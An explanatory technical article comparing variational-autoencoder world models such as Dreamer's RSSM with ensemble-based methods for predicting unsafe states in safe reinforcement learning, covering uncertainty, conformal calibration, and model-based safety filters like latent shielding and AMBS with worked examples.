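# Variational autoencoder world models for predicting unsafe states in reinforcement learning, compared with ensembles of learned models

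## What does it take to foresee an unsafe state?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain situations, often while it is still learning. One way to do this is to train, alongside the agent, a model of the environment that the agent can use to predict the result of an action before taking it.

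### Basic terms

Suppose a car drives itself down a test track that ends at a wall. The *state* is everything about the car and the track that affects what happens next, such as position, speed, tyre grip and ice on the road. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver, here a camera image. Every fifth of a second the car chooses an *action*: accelerate, brake or coast. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action the car receives a *reward*, here a number that is larger the faster the car covers the track. Training aims to maximise the total reward over time, not just the next reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this aim as central to the subject. A discount factor γ just below 1 usually makes later rewards count for slightly less.

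The camera does not show the whole state, a limitation called *partial observability*. A single image shows how far away the wall is, but not how fast the car is approaching it, and no image shows ice under a dusting of snow. A model with memory can estimate the speed from two images taken a fifth of a second apart, but it can't detect the ice until the wheels slip.

An *unsafe state* is one that the designer has marked as forbidden, here any state in which the car touches the wall. Each entry into an unsafe state is a *violation*. Designers can often list the unsafe states in advance. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the examples of a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. Designers usually cannot list the earlier states that lead to unsafe ones, because those depend on how the system moves.

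### The constrained problem

The standard formulation keeps reward and safety apart. In the notation of Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, a policy π has an expected total reward J(π) and an expected total cost J_c(π). The cost of a step can be 1 if the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

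where d is a limit that the designer chooses. Without discounting, J_c is simply the average number of violations per run, and d = 0.01 permits one crash in a hundred runs.

A limit on expected cost only keeps the average down over many runs. It does not rule out any particular crash, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out. A stricter version requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this version as hard to learn and note that engineers often enforce it from outside with a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe.

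One way to discourage crashes is to subtract a large penalty from the reward for each one. Bista objects that an agent facing a penalty of 100 points may still choose to crash, because it expects to earn more elsewhere or because its estimates are poor in situations it has rarely met. Thomas and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty does make the best policy safe, provided that a crash follows within a known number of steps once it has become inevitable. The two positions are compatible, since the proof concerns the best possible policy and Bista's objection concerns the imperfect policies that training produces. Many algorithms adjust the penalty as they train on the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ while the measured cost exceeds a limit d and lowering it when the cost is below d. But λ rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit, so the agent may crash many times while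 λ is still adapting.

For this reason, violations during training need to be counted separately from violations after it. One car might hit the wall 400 times while learning and never again. Another might finish training without a crash because a safety filter blocked every bad action, then crash on its first run without the filter. The first car is better if training takes place in a simulator, but on a real track its training would have wrecked 400 cars. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of the field as meeting the constraints both during and after training.

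### Learning from crashes and learning from a model

An agent that learns only by trial and error has to crash before it can learn to foresee a crash. Until the first collision, the car's data contain no penalties. Braking 10 metres from the wall has earned more reward than braking at 60 metres, so training teaches the car to brake later. When the car does crash, the penalty falls on the last action, although the mistake may have come several seconds earlier. The algorithm has to pass the penalty back to earlier actions through its value estimates, which usually takes more crashes. A teacher can prevent these crashes by foreseeing danger on the agent's behalf. Thomas and colleagues cite work in which a teacher intervened at dangerous states and the agent completed training with no violations.

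An agent can also foresee unsafe states with a *dynamics model*, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The model can train on uneventful data. For example, the car can learn how its brakes behave from ordinary stops in the middle of the track. To test an action near the wall, the agent feeds the current state and the candidate action into the model, then feeds the predicted state back in with a further action, and so on. The resulting sequence is an *imagined rollout*. If it reaches a state that the designer has marked as unsafe, the agent tries a different action. The agent can make this check without an earlier crash because the designer has already specified where the wall is, and the model only has to predict the car's position.

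How far ahead a rollout must reach depends on how long the car takes to stop. Suppose the car travels at 24 metres per second (about 86 km/h) and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It then needs 3 seconds and 36 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, the car has not hit anything, but every available action leads to a collision. Thomas and colleagues, whose example has a pedestrian instead of a wall, observe that the agent never needs to plan further ahead than the stopping time, which here is 3 seconds, or 15 actions. A rollout of only 5 actions would not predict a collision from 30 metres, and by the time it did, braking could no longer prevent one.

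### Compounding error

Even over fifteen steps, errors can build up because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If the model overestimates the car's speed by half a metre per second, its predicted position drifts another 10 centimetres from the true position at every step.

Take first a single error that grows by 10% a step. After 15 steps it is 1.1¹⁵, or about 4.2, times its original size, so 10 centimetres become 42. A real model also makes a fresh error at each step. For that case *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound:

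error after k steps ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

Here ε is the largest error the model makes in one step, and L is the largest factor by which the true dynamics can multiply the distance between two nearby states in one step. With ε at 10 centimetres and 15 steps, the bound is 1.5 metres if L is 1, about 3.2 metres if L is 1.1, and about 0.8 metres if L is 0.9, where the system pulls nearby states together. The bound grows linearly with the number of steps when L equals 1 and exponentially when L exceeds 1. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), exponential growth is usual in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot handles objects.

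The bound can be too high because it describes the worst case, and in practice errors of opposite sign partly cancel. It can also be too low, since it relies on ε holding everywhere the rollout goes. Thomas and colleagues note that predicted states may fall outside the model's training data, and there the one-step error may be much larger than tests on familiar data suggest.

Shorter rollouts reduce the problem, but the stopping time limits how short they can be. Planning again from a new observation after every action keeps errors from carrying over from one plan to the next. A model can also be trained to predict the state 15 steps ahead directly, which avoids feeding its predictions back in as inputs. However, *Beyond Myopic World Models* acknowledges that the longer jump can be harder to learn.

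Planning adds another problem, because an agent that compares a thousand action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted outcome will tend to pick one whose outcome the model has overestimated. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that assign high value to sequences that could never succeed in the real environment. For safety, the harmful errors are those that leave a danger out of the prediction. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *World Models*, show frames from a generated driving video in which several parked cars vanish from one frame to the next. If the wall vanished from a rollout in the same way, the agent would have no reason to brake.

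### Two kinds of uncertainty

The model's predictions would be more useful with a measure of how far to trust them. A prediction can be doubtful for two different reasons, which call for different responses.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness or missing information that more training data would not remove. Two stops can begin with identical camera images and end 4 metres apart because one road had a patch of ice that the camera could not see. A thousand more stops would teach the model how much the results vary, but not which road is icy. The sensible response is to leave a wider safety margin or use a better sensor.

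*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from too little training data or from imperfect learning. If the car has made thousands of stops from 10 metres per second but only six from 24, its predictions at the higher speed are based on very little data. More fast stops would fix this, but caution is warranted until the car has made them.

An input is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the data on which the model was trained. For example, a driving model trained only in clear weather has never seen images like those it receives in thick fog. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists road visibility and traffic density among the conditions that can differ between training and deployment in driving. Out-of-distribution inputs should produce high epistemic uncertainty, but this is not guaranteed, because a neural network returns an output for any input, and its output for fog may look as definite as its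 output for sunshine.

### Conformal calibration

An agent that can measure its error or uncertainty still needs a threshold that determines how large the measure must be before the car brakes. *Conformal calibration* sets that threshold using examples held out from training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty, from any model, into one with a guarantee.

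For the car, an engineer could record 99 stops, hold them out of training, and score each one by how many metres further the car rolled than the model predicted. The engineer would then choose an acceptable error rate, say 5%, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n scores and an error rate α, the rule in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) selects the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 1.8 metres, the agent should accept an action only when the rollout still lets the car stop more than 1.8 metres short of the wall.

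*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) gives an informal proof of why this works, based on ranking. If the new stop is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds however good or bad the model is, though a poor model produces large scores and therefore a large margin. With fewer than 19 held-out stops, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and no finite margin carries the 5% guarantee.

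Angelopoulos and Bates show that, barring ties, coverage with 99 scores lies between 95% and 96%. This is an average over the choice of held-out stops and over the new stop, so an unlucky set of 99 can give a margin that is too small. The 5% of stops where the margin fails may also cluster, for instance on wet roads, where failures are especially dangerous.

The margin relies on the assumption that new cases resemble the held-out ones. This is called exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Fog breaks the assumption, and the agent's own learning can too. Suppose the 99 stops came from a cautious policy that braked early, and training then produces a policy that brakes at the last moment from full speed. The old scores no longer describe the new stops. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and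 colleagues, 2025) describes a version with a pedestrian, where data on people crossing in front of a slow car do not represent people facing an accelerating one. The problem is circular because the margin affects the policy, and the policy affects the data used to set the margin. The paper's method bounds how much a given policy change could alter the pedestrian's path, widens the margin by that amount, and recalibrates after each round. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) belongs to a line of work that reweights the calibration data to match the new policy. Both methods assume a safe policy to start from, which a car that has never driven may not have.

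### Two families of method

The methods compared here fall into two families, both of which rely on learned dynamics. The first uses a latent world model, trained like a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct them), to turn camera images into a compact *latent state* and predict future danger from it. This approach mainly addresses partial observability and the large size of images. The second family trains several dynamics models on the same task and treats their disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, mainly to address the risk that a prediction is wrong. The two approaches can be combined, for example by training an ensemble to predict the next latent state.

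## How does a variational autoencoder world model predict what happens next?

The compression step in a latent world model comes from the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Later designs added memory and prediction.

### Compressing one image

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, but the images from a car's camera differ in far fewer ways, such as the distance to the wall, the angle of the road and the light. An autoencoder takes advantage of this with two neural networks. The *encoder* turns the image into a short vector of, say, 32 numbers, and the *decoder* rebuilds an approximation of the image from that vector.

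In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution instead of a single vector. Let x be the image and z the latent vector. For each dimension of z, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a normal (or Gaussian) distribution. Together these distributions form q(z | x). The model then draws each dimension as

z = μ + σn,

where n is a random number from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Writing the draw this way confines the randomness to n, so training can still adjust μ and σ by ordinary gradient methods. The decoder takes z and outputs a distribution over images, p(x | z).

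Training adjusts both networks to minimise

loss = −E[ln p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and E is the average over draws of z. If the decoder's distribution is normal with a variance of 1, this term is half the squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones, plus a constant.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a reference distribution p(z), called the *prior*. Here the prior is the standard normal. The divergence is the average of ln q(z | x) − ln p(z) over draws of z from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For one dimension, it works out as

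KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL divergence is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The shifted mean accounts for 0.50 nats and the narrower spread for the other 0.32.

An encoder could bring the KL to zero by outputting a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, but z would then carry no information. To convey the distance to the wall, the encoder has to give near and far walls different means and keep σ small enough that their draws can be told apart. Both raise the KL. The KL therefore penalizes information in z, and training tends to keep a detail only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the KL.

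Kingma and Welling derive the loss from a more basic aim, which is to make the real images probable under the model. Computing that probability, p(x), would require adding up the contributions of every possible z, which is impractical with neural networks. They show that

ln p(x) = −loss + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)),

where p(z | x) is the exact distribution of latent vectors that could have produced the image. Since a KL divergence is never negative, −loss is never larger than ln p(x). Lowering the loss raises this lower bound, known as the *variational lower bound*.

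### Adding memory to a finished autoencoder

A latent vector computed from one image, like the image itself, does not show how fast the car is approaching the wall. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, dealt with this by training a second network after the autoencoder. For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 runs with random actions, trained the autoencoder on the frames, and used it to convert every frame into a vector of 32 numbers. They then trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory vector h from each step to the next, to predict

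P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t),

the distribution of the next latent vector given the current action, latent vector and memory.

The network outputs a weighted mixture of five normal distributions, which helps when an event either happens or doesn't. In the pair's other test, a scenario from the video game Doom, monsters throw fireballs that the player must dodge. A mixture can give "fireball" and "no fireball" separate peaks, whereas a single normal distribution would have to cover both with one.

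In the driving game, a small controller that received only z averaged 632 points over 100 random tracks, with a standard deviation of 251. Adding the memory, h, raised the average to 906, above the 900 points needed to solve the game, and reduced the standard deviation to 21. For Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber also trained the recurrent network to predict whether the player would die in the next frame, and treated any probability above 50% as a death. This death predictor was an early version of the hazard predictors that safe agents use.

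*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) builds on this design to plan driving in a version of the racing game with potholes and other cars. The design has a weakness that *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes as "memoryless" encoding. The encoder processes each image without access to the recurrent network's memory, so if spray hides the wall for a moment, that frame's z has no information about the wall and only h can preserve it. The autoencoder also finishes training before the recurrent network starts, so it is not trained to produce latent vectors that are easy to predict.

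### The recurrent state-space model

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, trained the encoder and the dynamics together. Their recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, was the basis of a planning agent called PlaNet and then of the first three versions of its successor, Dreamer. Its latent state has a deterministic part h_t, which serves as memory, and a random part z_t. At each step the model computes three things:

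1. The memory, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), where f is a recurrent network.
2. The *prior*, p(z_t | h_t), which predicts the random part before the new image arrives.
3. The *posterior*, q(z_t | h_t, x_t), which estimates the random part using the new image x_t.

The prior is no longer a fixed standard normal. A network computes it from the memory, so it changes with what the car has seen and done. The loss for each step is

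−ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) + KL(q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t)),

plus a similar term for predicting the reward. This is the autoencoder's loss again, applied to a sequence, but the KL now measures how much the new image changed the model's estimate.

The earlier numbers show how this trains the dynamics. Suppose one dimension of z tracks how far the car has slid, although single dimensions in a real model rarely have such a clear meaning. Before the image arrives, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image reveals a slide, and the posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so the KL is 0.82 nats. If training moves the prior to mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.6, the KL drops to about 0.04. In similar situations, the model will then predict the slide before the camera shows it.

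Training could also reduce the KL by moving the posterior towards the prior, which would discard information from the image. This is a danger early in training, when the prior is still poor. DreamerV2, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), addresses it by putting 80% of the KL's weight on improving the prior and 20% on simplifying the posterior. This beat the ordinary KL on 44 of 55 Atari games and did worse on 6. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses weights of 1 for the prior and 0.1 for the posterior, and ignores the KL at any step where it is below 1 nat. The threshold applies to the sum over all dimensions, so the 0.82 nats in the example would lead to a correction only if other dimensions brought the total above 1.

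Hafner and colleagues tested whether PlaNet's state needs both parts. A model with only the random part has trouble carrying information across many steps because each step adds new noise, while a model with only the deterministic part predicts a single future for each sequence of actions. On six simulated control tasks, they found that both parts helped and that the agent did not learn at all without the random one. They suggest that the random part helps because the tasks look random to an agent that cannot see the full starting state, or because the noise leads the planner to choose actions with some margin for error. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

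DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 also replace the normal distributions in z with categorical ones. In DreamerV2, z consists of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values. The change improved results on 42 of the 55 Atari games and worsened them on 8. Hafner and colleagues do not know why, but one of their hypotheses is that categories can represent sharply different outcomes. When a braking car may either grip or slide, a categorical prior can assign 90% probability to one value and 10% to another, while a normal prior that covers both outcomes must also cover everything in between.

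The newest version, Dreamer 4, no longer uses this design. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it compresses video with an autoencoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of the input, and predicts with a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. The RSSM still matters here because much of the research on predicting unsafe states builds on it.

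### From an observation to a predicted hazard

To test an action, the agent needs states for which no images exist yet. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), Dreamer samples the random part of its state from the posterior while observing and from the prior while imagining. An imagined rollout therefore starts from a state based on a real image and continues without any more images.

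The car from the test track is now 50 metres from the wall and moving at 24 metres per second. The agent tests what would happen if it kept coasting. For simplicity, the car loses no speed as it coasts, so it covers 4.8 metres in each fifth-of-a-second action.

1. The camera delivers the image x₀. The encoder combines it with the memory h₀, which already reflects the car's speed, and the model draws z₀ from the posterior.
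2. The recurrent network computes h₁ from h₀, z₀ and the action "coast".
3. The model draws z₁ from the prior p(z₁ | h₁), since there is no image x₁.
4. A *violation predictor*, a small additional network, takes h₁ and z₁ and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether this state is unsafe. Here it might be 0.001.
5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4 from the new state. After ten actions the imagined car is 2 metres from the wall, and at the eleventh the score jumps to, say, 0.97.

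The warning arrives early enough for the car to coast for two more actions and still brake in time. The car needs 36 metres to stop, and a third coasting action would leave only 35.6 metres.

The rollout doesn't use the decoder, so it takes little compute. DreamerV2 could run 2,500 imagined rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor. An engineer can still use the decoder to inspect a rollout. For example, Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3's model five images of a maze and a list of actions, then decoded its predictions for the next 45 frames.

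He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, attached a violation predictor to an RSSM in this way, as part of a safety filter that they call latent shielding. Their predictor trains together with the rest of the model, on recorded steps that carry the label safe or unsafe. It uses a weighted cross-entropy loss, a standard form of which is

−w y ln v − (1 − y) ln(1 − v).

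Here v is the predictor's score, y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight. If only one recorded state in a thousand is a violation, a predictor that labels every state safe is right 99.9% of the time. A large w increases the loss for each missed violation, but it also distorts the score. With w = 20, the loss is lowest when states that are unsafe 5% of the time receive a score of about 0.51. The score therefore shouldn't be read as a probability, and it is better to set the alarm threshold on held-out examples, as in conformal calibration.

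The safe and unsafe labels are necessary because the designer cannot mark the wall in a latent state, whose dimensions have no meaning fixed in advance. Unlike a model that predicts the car's position, a learned violation predictor therefore needs examples of violations, whether from a simulator, old recordings or the agent's own crashes. Another option is to train an extra decoder that turns the latent state into physical quantities, and apply the designer's rule to those. Training this decoder requires recordings of the true physical state. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained one to measure an RSSM's errors and note that its accuracy was limited.

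Dreamer already has a related component that predicts whether the episode will continue. If every crash ends the episode, a predicted ending may mean a crash, but the episode also ends when the car safely completes its run.

The RSSM is also trained differently from how a rollout uses it. In training, the KL compares the prior with the posterior one step ahead, starting from a state based on real images, whereas the rollout above applies the prior eleven times in a row. For PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues devised an additional loss, latent overshooting, that also compares predictions made several steps ahead with later posteriors. It helped several other models, but their final RSSM did not need it. They judged this by the agent's task performance, which is a weaker test than whether the model predicts rare accidents.

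### What the model's randomness represents

Because z is random, repeating a rollout with the same actions gives a different future each time. He and colleagues sample several futures and estimate the risk as the share that contain a predicted violation. If 12 of 100 rollouts end at the wall, the estimate is 12%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The estimate depends on how the model samples. Ha and Schmidhuber varied a setting called temperature, which makes the draws of z more random as it increases. At each temperature, they trained a Doom player entirely inside the model, then tested it in the real game. The scores are the average number of time steps survived, up to a maximum of 2,100.

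| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never threw a fireball, because the model never sampled from the part of the mixture in which fireballs form. The player learned nothing about dodging and scored slightly lower in the real game than the 210 achieved with random actions. A safety check based on such rollouts would have detected no danger. Raising the temperature helped up to a point, but it adds randomness in familiar and unfamiliar situations alike.

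Even with well-chosen sampling, the spread of the futures reflects only the variation that the model has learned. If the car hit hidden ice in one recorded stop in ten, a well-trained model should make it slide in about one imagined stop in ten. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty. If the recordings contain no ice, the car may stop safely in all 100 rollouts, and probably in 10,000 as well. More samples describe the model's prediction more precisely, but they all come from the same weights. Epistemic uncertainty concerns what other weights that fit the recorded stops equally well would predict for an icy road. Drawing z again does not change the weights, so it cannot show this. An unfamiliar input might produce a wide spread, but training does not ensure that it will.

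Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also conclude that the RSSM performs well "without capturing epistemic uncertainty". They find that it tends to overestimate aleatoric uncertainty, so a wide spread is not clear evidence that the environment is random either.

The KL between posterior and prior is of limited use as a warning, although it is large when an image contradicts the prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest using their model's prediction error in a similar way, to direct an agent towards places it does not know. But a patch of ice also produces a large error, even for a model that has seen many of them. More importantly, both measures require a real image, which an imagined state does not have. To estimate epistemic uncertainty during a rollout, Berger and colleagues had to add a separate ensemble of five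 networks to the RSSM and measure how far their predictions differed.

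## How can an agent check an action in the model before taking it?

An imagined rollout can prevent an accident only if the agent acts on the result. Latent shielding, the safety filter that He and colleagues built on the RSSM, runs each proposed action through the model before the agent takes it. Earlier filters of this kind, called shields, needed a hand-written model of the environment or access to its simulator, whereas latent shielding needs only the learned model and the labelled states.

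### The check, step by step

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The model predicts the result of that action from the current latent state, then continues until the rollout is H steps long. The policy chooses the later actions, with a little random noise added so that the rollouts cover more possibilities.
3. The model repeats this N times to sample N different futures.
4. The violation predictor labels every predicted state safe or unsafe. A future with at least one unsafe state counts as bad.
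5. If the share of bad futures exceeds a threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action.

The violation predictor's weighted loss is part of the model's overall loss, so training also shapes the latent state to carry information about danger. He et al. set the weight on violations to 3. With this weight and a cut-off of 0.5, the predictor labels a state unsafe when its chance of being unsafe exceeds 25%.

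Letting the policy choose the later actions saves computation. An earlier method, bounded prescience shielding, searches the possible action sequences in the true simulator. With five actions and six steps, there are 15,625 sequences, most of which the agent would never take.

To find a replacement, the filter tries the other actions in the model until one leads to a safe future. If none does, the agent takes a random action. This is a weak last resort for the car on the test track, because a random action might make the car accelerate when a collision looks certain. Hard braking would at least reduce the impact speed.

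### How often the filter acts

Suppose the filter samples 20 futures and uses a threshold of 0.15. Three bad futures make exactly 15%, which does not exceed the threshold, so the filter acts on four or more. If each future has a chance p of containing a violation, according to the model, then

P(filter acts) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k futures are bad. At p = 10%, the chances of zero, one, two and three bad futures are 12.2%, 27.0%, 28.5% and 19.0%. They add up to about 87%, so the filter acts only 13% of the time. At p = 30%, it acts 89% of the time.

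The agent repeats the check at every step, so the filter has more opportunities to act. If the risk stays at 10% for three actions in a row, the filter has about a 35% chance of acting at least once. This helps only while the agent can still avoid the accident.

He and colleagues give conflicting accounts of their settings. In their main text, the threshold for one task falls from 0.5 to 0.125 during training, and the filter samples 20 futures in the other task. Their list of settings has a fixed threshold of 0.15 for both tasks and only 10 futures for the second. The choice makes a real difference to how often the filter acts:

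| Chance of a violation in the model | 20 futures, threshold 0.15 | 10 futures, threshold 0.15 | 20 futures, threshold 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 9% | 8% |
| 10% | 13% | 26% | 32% |
| 20% | 59% | 62% | 79% |
| 30% | 89% | 85% | 96% |

With a threshold of 0.5, at least 11 of the 20 futures would have to be bad to trigger the filter. An action with a 30% chance of a violation would then trigger it only about 2% of the time.

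### Training with the filter

If the filter always blocks a policy's dangerous actions, training does little to discourage the policy from proposing them. He et al. therefore replace the reward with a fixed negative number whenever a violation occurs or the filter intervenes. Over time, the policy proposes fewer dangerous actions and the filter intervenes less often. However, false alarms receive the same penalty as correct ones, so the policy also learns to avoid safe actions that the filter wrongly blocks.

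False alarms are a particular problem early in training. An untrained violation predictor might label every state unsafe. The filter would then block every action the policy proposed, the agent would explore very little, and the predictor would not get the data it needs to improve. He and colleagues avoid this by phasing the filter in. In their grid task, it is off for the first 10 episodes, then on every third episode, then every second, and always on after 30 episodes. Over the first 100 episodes, agents with this schedule earned consistently more reward than agents with the filter on from the start.

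This leaves the agent unprotected when it has learned the least. An episode on the grid lasts 500 steps, so the first 10 episodes amount to 5,000 unfiltered steps. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach with a filter that learns a model of transition probabilities. The filter initially treats every action as unsafe, so it mostly uses its fallback rule, and it allows more actions as the model improves. In most of the environments tested, this led to about as many violations as a filter given the true model. The approach requires a fallback rule that is reasonably safe from the start and still lets the agent collect useful data.

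### What the tests found

He and colleagues tested latent shielding in two simple environments. In the first, the agent sees an image of a grid and moves between targets while avoiding red squares. The grid is either fixed or newly generated. In the second, a car must drive as close as possible to the edge of a cliff without going over. The agent receives the distance and speed as numbers, and at each step the controls have a 10% or 50% chance of repeating the previous action.

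The comparison included Dreamer without a filter, Dreamer with a bounded prescience shield that used the true simulator, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which learns without a model and limits expected cost. The results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Violations | Latent shielding | Unfiltered Dreamer | Shield with true simulator | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
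| Fixed grid | Test, per episode | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 | 13.43 |
| | Training, total | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 | 16,455 |
| Generated grids | Test, per episode | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 | 19.60 |
| | Training, total | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 | 18,705 |
| Cliff, 10% sticking | Test, per episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 |
| | Training, total | 58 | 90 | 24 | 973 |
| Cliff, 50% sticking | Test, per episode | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
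| | Training, total | 92 | 158 | 80 | 3,126 |

CPO trained for two to five times as many steps as the others, so its training totals are not directly comparable.

On both kinds of grid, latent shielding cut test violations by a factor of 7.5, and the agent earned more reward than unfiltered Dreamer. Training violations fell by 45% on the fixed grid. They fell by only 8% on the generated grids, where the agent kept meeting new layouts, and that drop was smaller than the variation between runs.

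The comparison with unfiltered Dreamer does not show how much of the improvement came from the filter, because the filtered agent also received the extra punishments. A run with the punishments but no filter would have separated the two effects.

The simulator-based shield prevented every violation on the grids, but its agent's world model made worse predictions ten steps ahead, judging by decoded images. He et al. suggest that this agent had trouble representing unsafe states because it never entered one. If so, a shield that blocks every violation during training could leave the agent with a poor model of the unsafe states it needs to predict.

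### The look-ahead limit

The filter can detect a violation only if it occurs within H steps. For the grid, He and colleagues set H to 2, which is enough when the agent can stop at any square. For the cliff, they set H to 6.

The car on the test track needs a horizon H longer than 6, because its rollouts have to cover the time it takes to stop. At 35 metres from the wall, the car can no longer stop in time, but with H at 6 the filter would still approve coasting because the rollout ends 6.2 metres before the wall.

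*Bounded safety*, the formal definition that latent shielding approximates, has the same gap. A policy meets this definition if, in every state where some trajectory stays safe for H steps, it follows such a trajectory. In a state where every trajectory leads to a violation within H steps, any action satisfies the definition. The car could therefore meet the definition at every step until it hits the wall.

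A longer rollout would detect the danger earlier, but model errors compound with each step. A longer rollout can also make the filter act too early, because the rollout follows the policy. If the policy has not yet learned to brake, a filter with a horizon of 15 actions would step in 72 metres from the wall, twice the distance the car needs. A policy that has learned to brake would not cause this false alarm, because its rollouts would include the braking.

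### Approximate model-based shielding

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) builds on latent shielding, using DreamerV3. The method, AMBS, replaces the random last resort with a learned fallback policy, which trains inside the world model like the main policy but only to minimise predicted violations. A designer who already has a good fallback, such as braking in a car, can use that instead. AMBS also adds an estimate of later danger to the end of each rollout, which extends the look-ahead from 15 steps to 30 without a longer rollout.

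Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games, with rules such as not crashing or not running out of oxygen. In all five, AMBS had fewer violations during training than both plain DreamerV3 and a version with an adaptive penalty. Violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in *Kung-Fu Master* and from 167,933 to 132,147 in *Enduro*, a racing game. Two agents without a world model had fewer violations than AMBS in *Enduro*. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

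Avoiding danger generally helps the score in these games, but in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the quickest route to a goal often passes through a hazard. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, found that AMBS gave erratic results there. They attribute this to the main policy repeatedly steering towards the hazard while the fallback policy keeps braking, so the robot makes no progress. They added a penalty for predicted violations to the main policy's training, much like the punishment signal in latent shielding. Over five runs on the simplest task, the version with a basic penalty had 9,354 violations in a million frames, against 24,996 for DreamerV3 with an adaptive penalty, and scored about 10% lower. In a run ten times as long, training with the basic penalty became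 unstable, while two more elaborate penalties were more stable.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

AMBS comes with a mathematical guarantee about the estimated risk. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the estimated chance of staying safe for the next n steps, and δ the chance that the error is larger than that. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, with a sufficiently accurate model, it is enough to sample

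m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

futures. Sampling from the real environment would take a quarter as many, because none of the allowed error would have to cover the model's mistakes.

For the Atari experiments, ε was 0.09 and the target was a 90% chance of staying safe over the next 30 steps. To allow for the error, the filter accepts an action only if at least 99% of the sampled futures are safe, which means at most five unsafe futures in 512 samples. With that many samples, the formula gives a δ of about 0.25, so the guarantee holds for any one check with only about 75% confidence. Raising this to 95% would take 911 samples. The formula covers the worst case, so the estimate will usually be more accurate than the formula guarantees.

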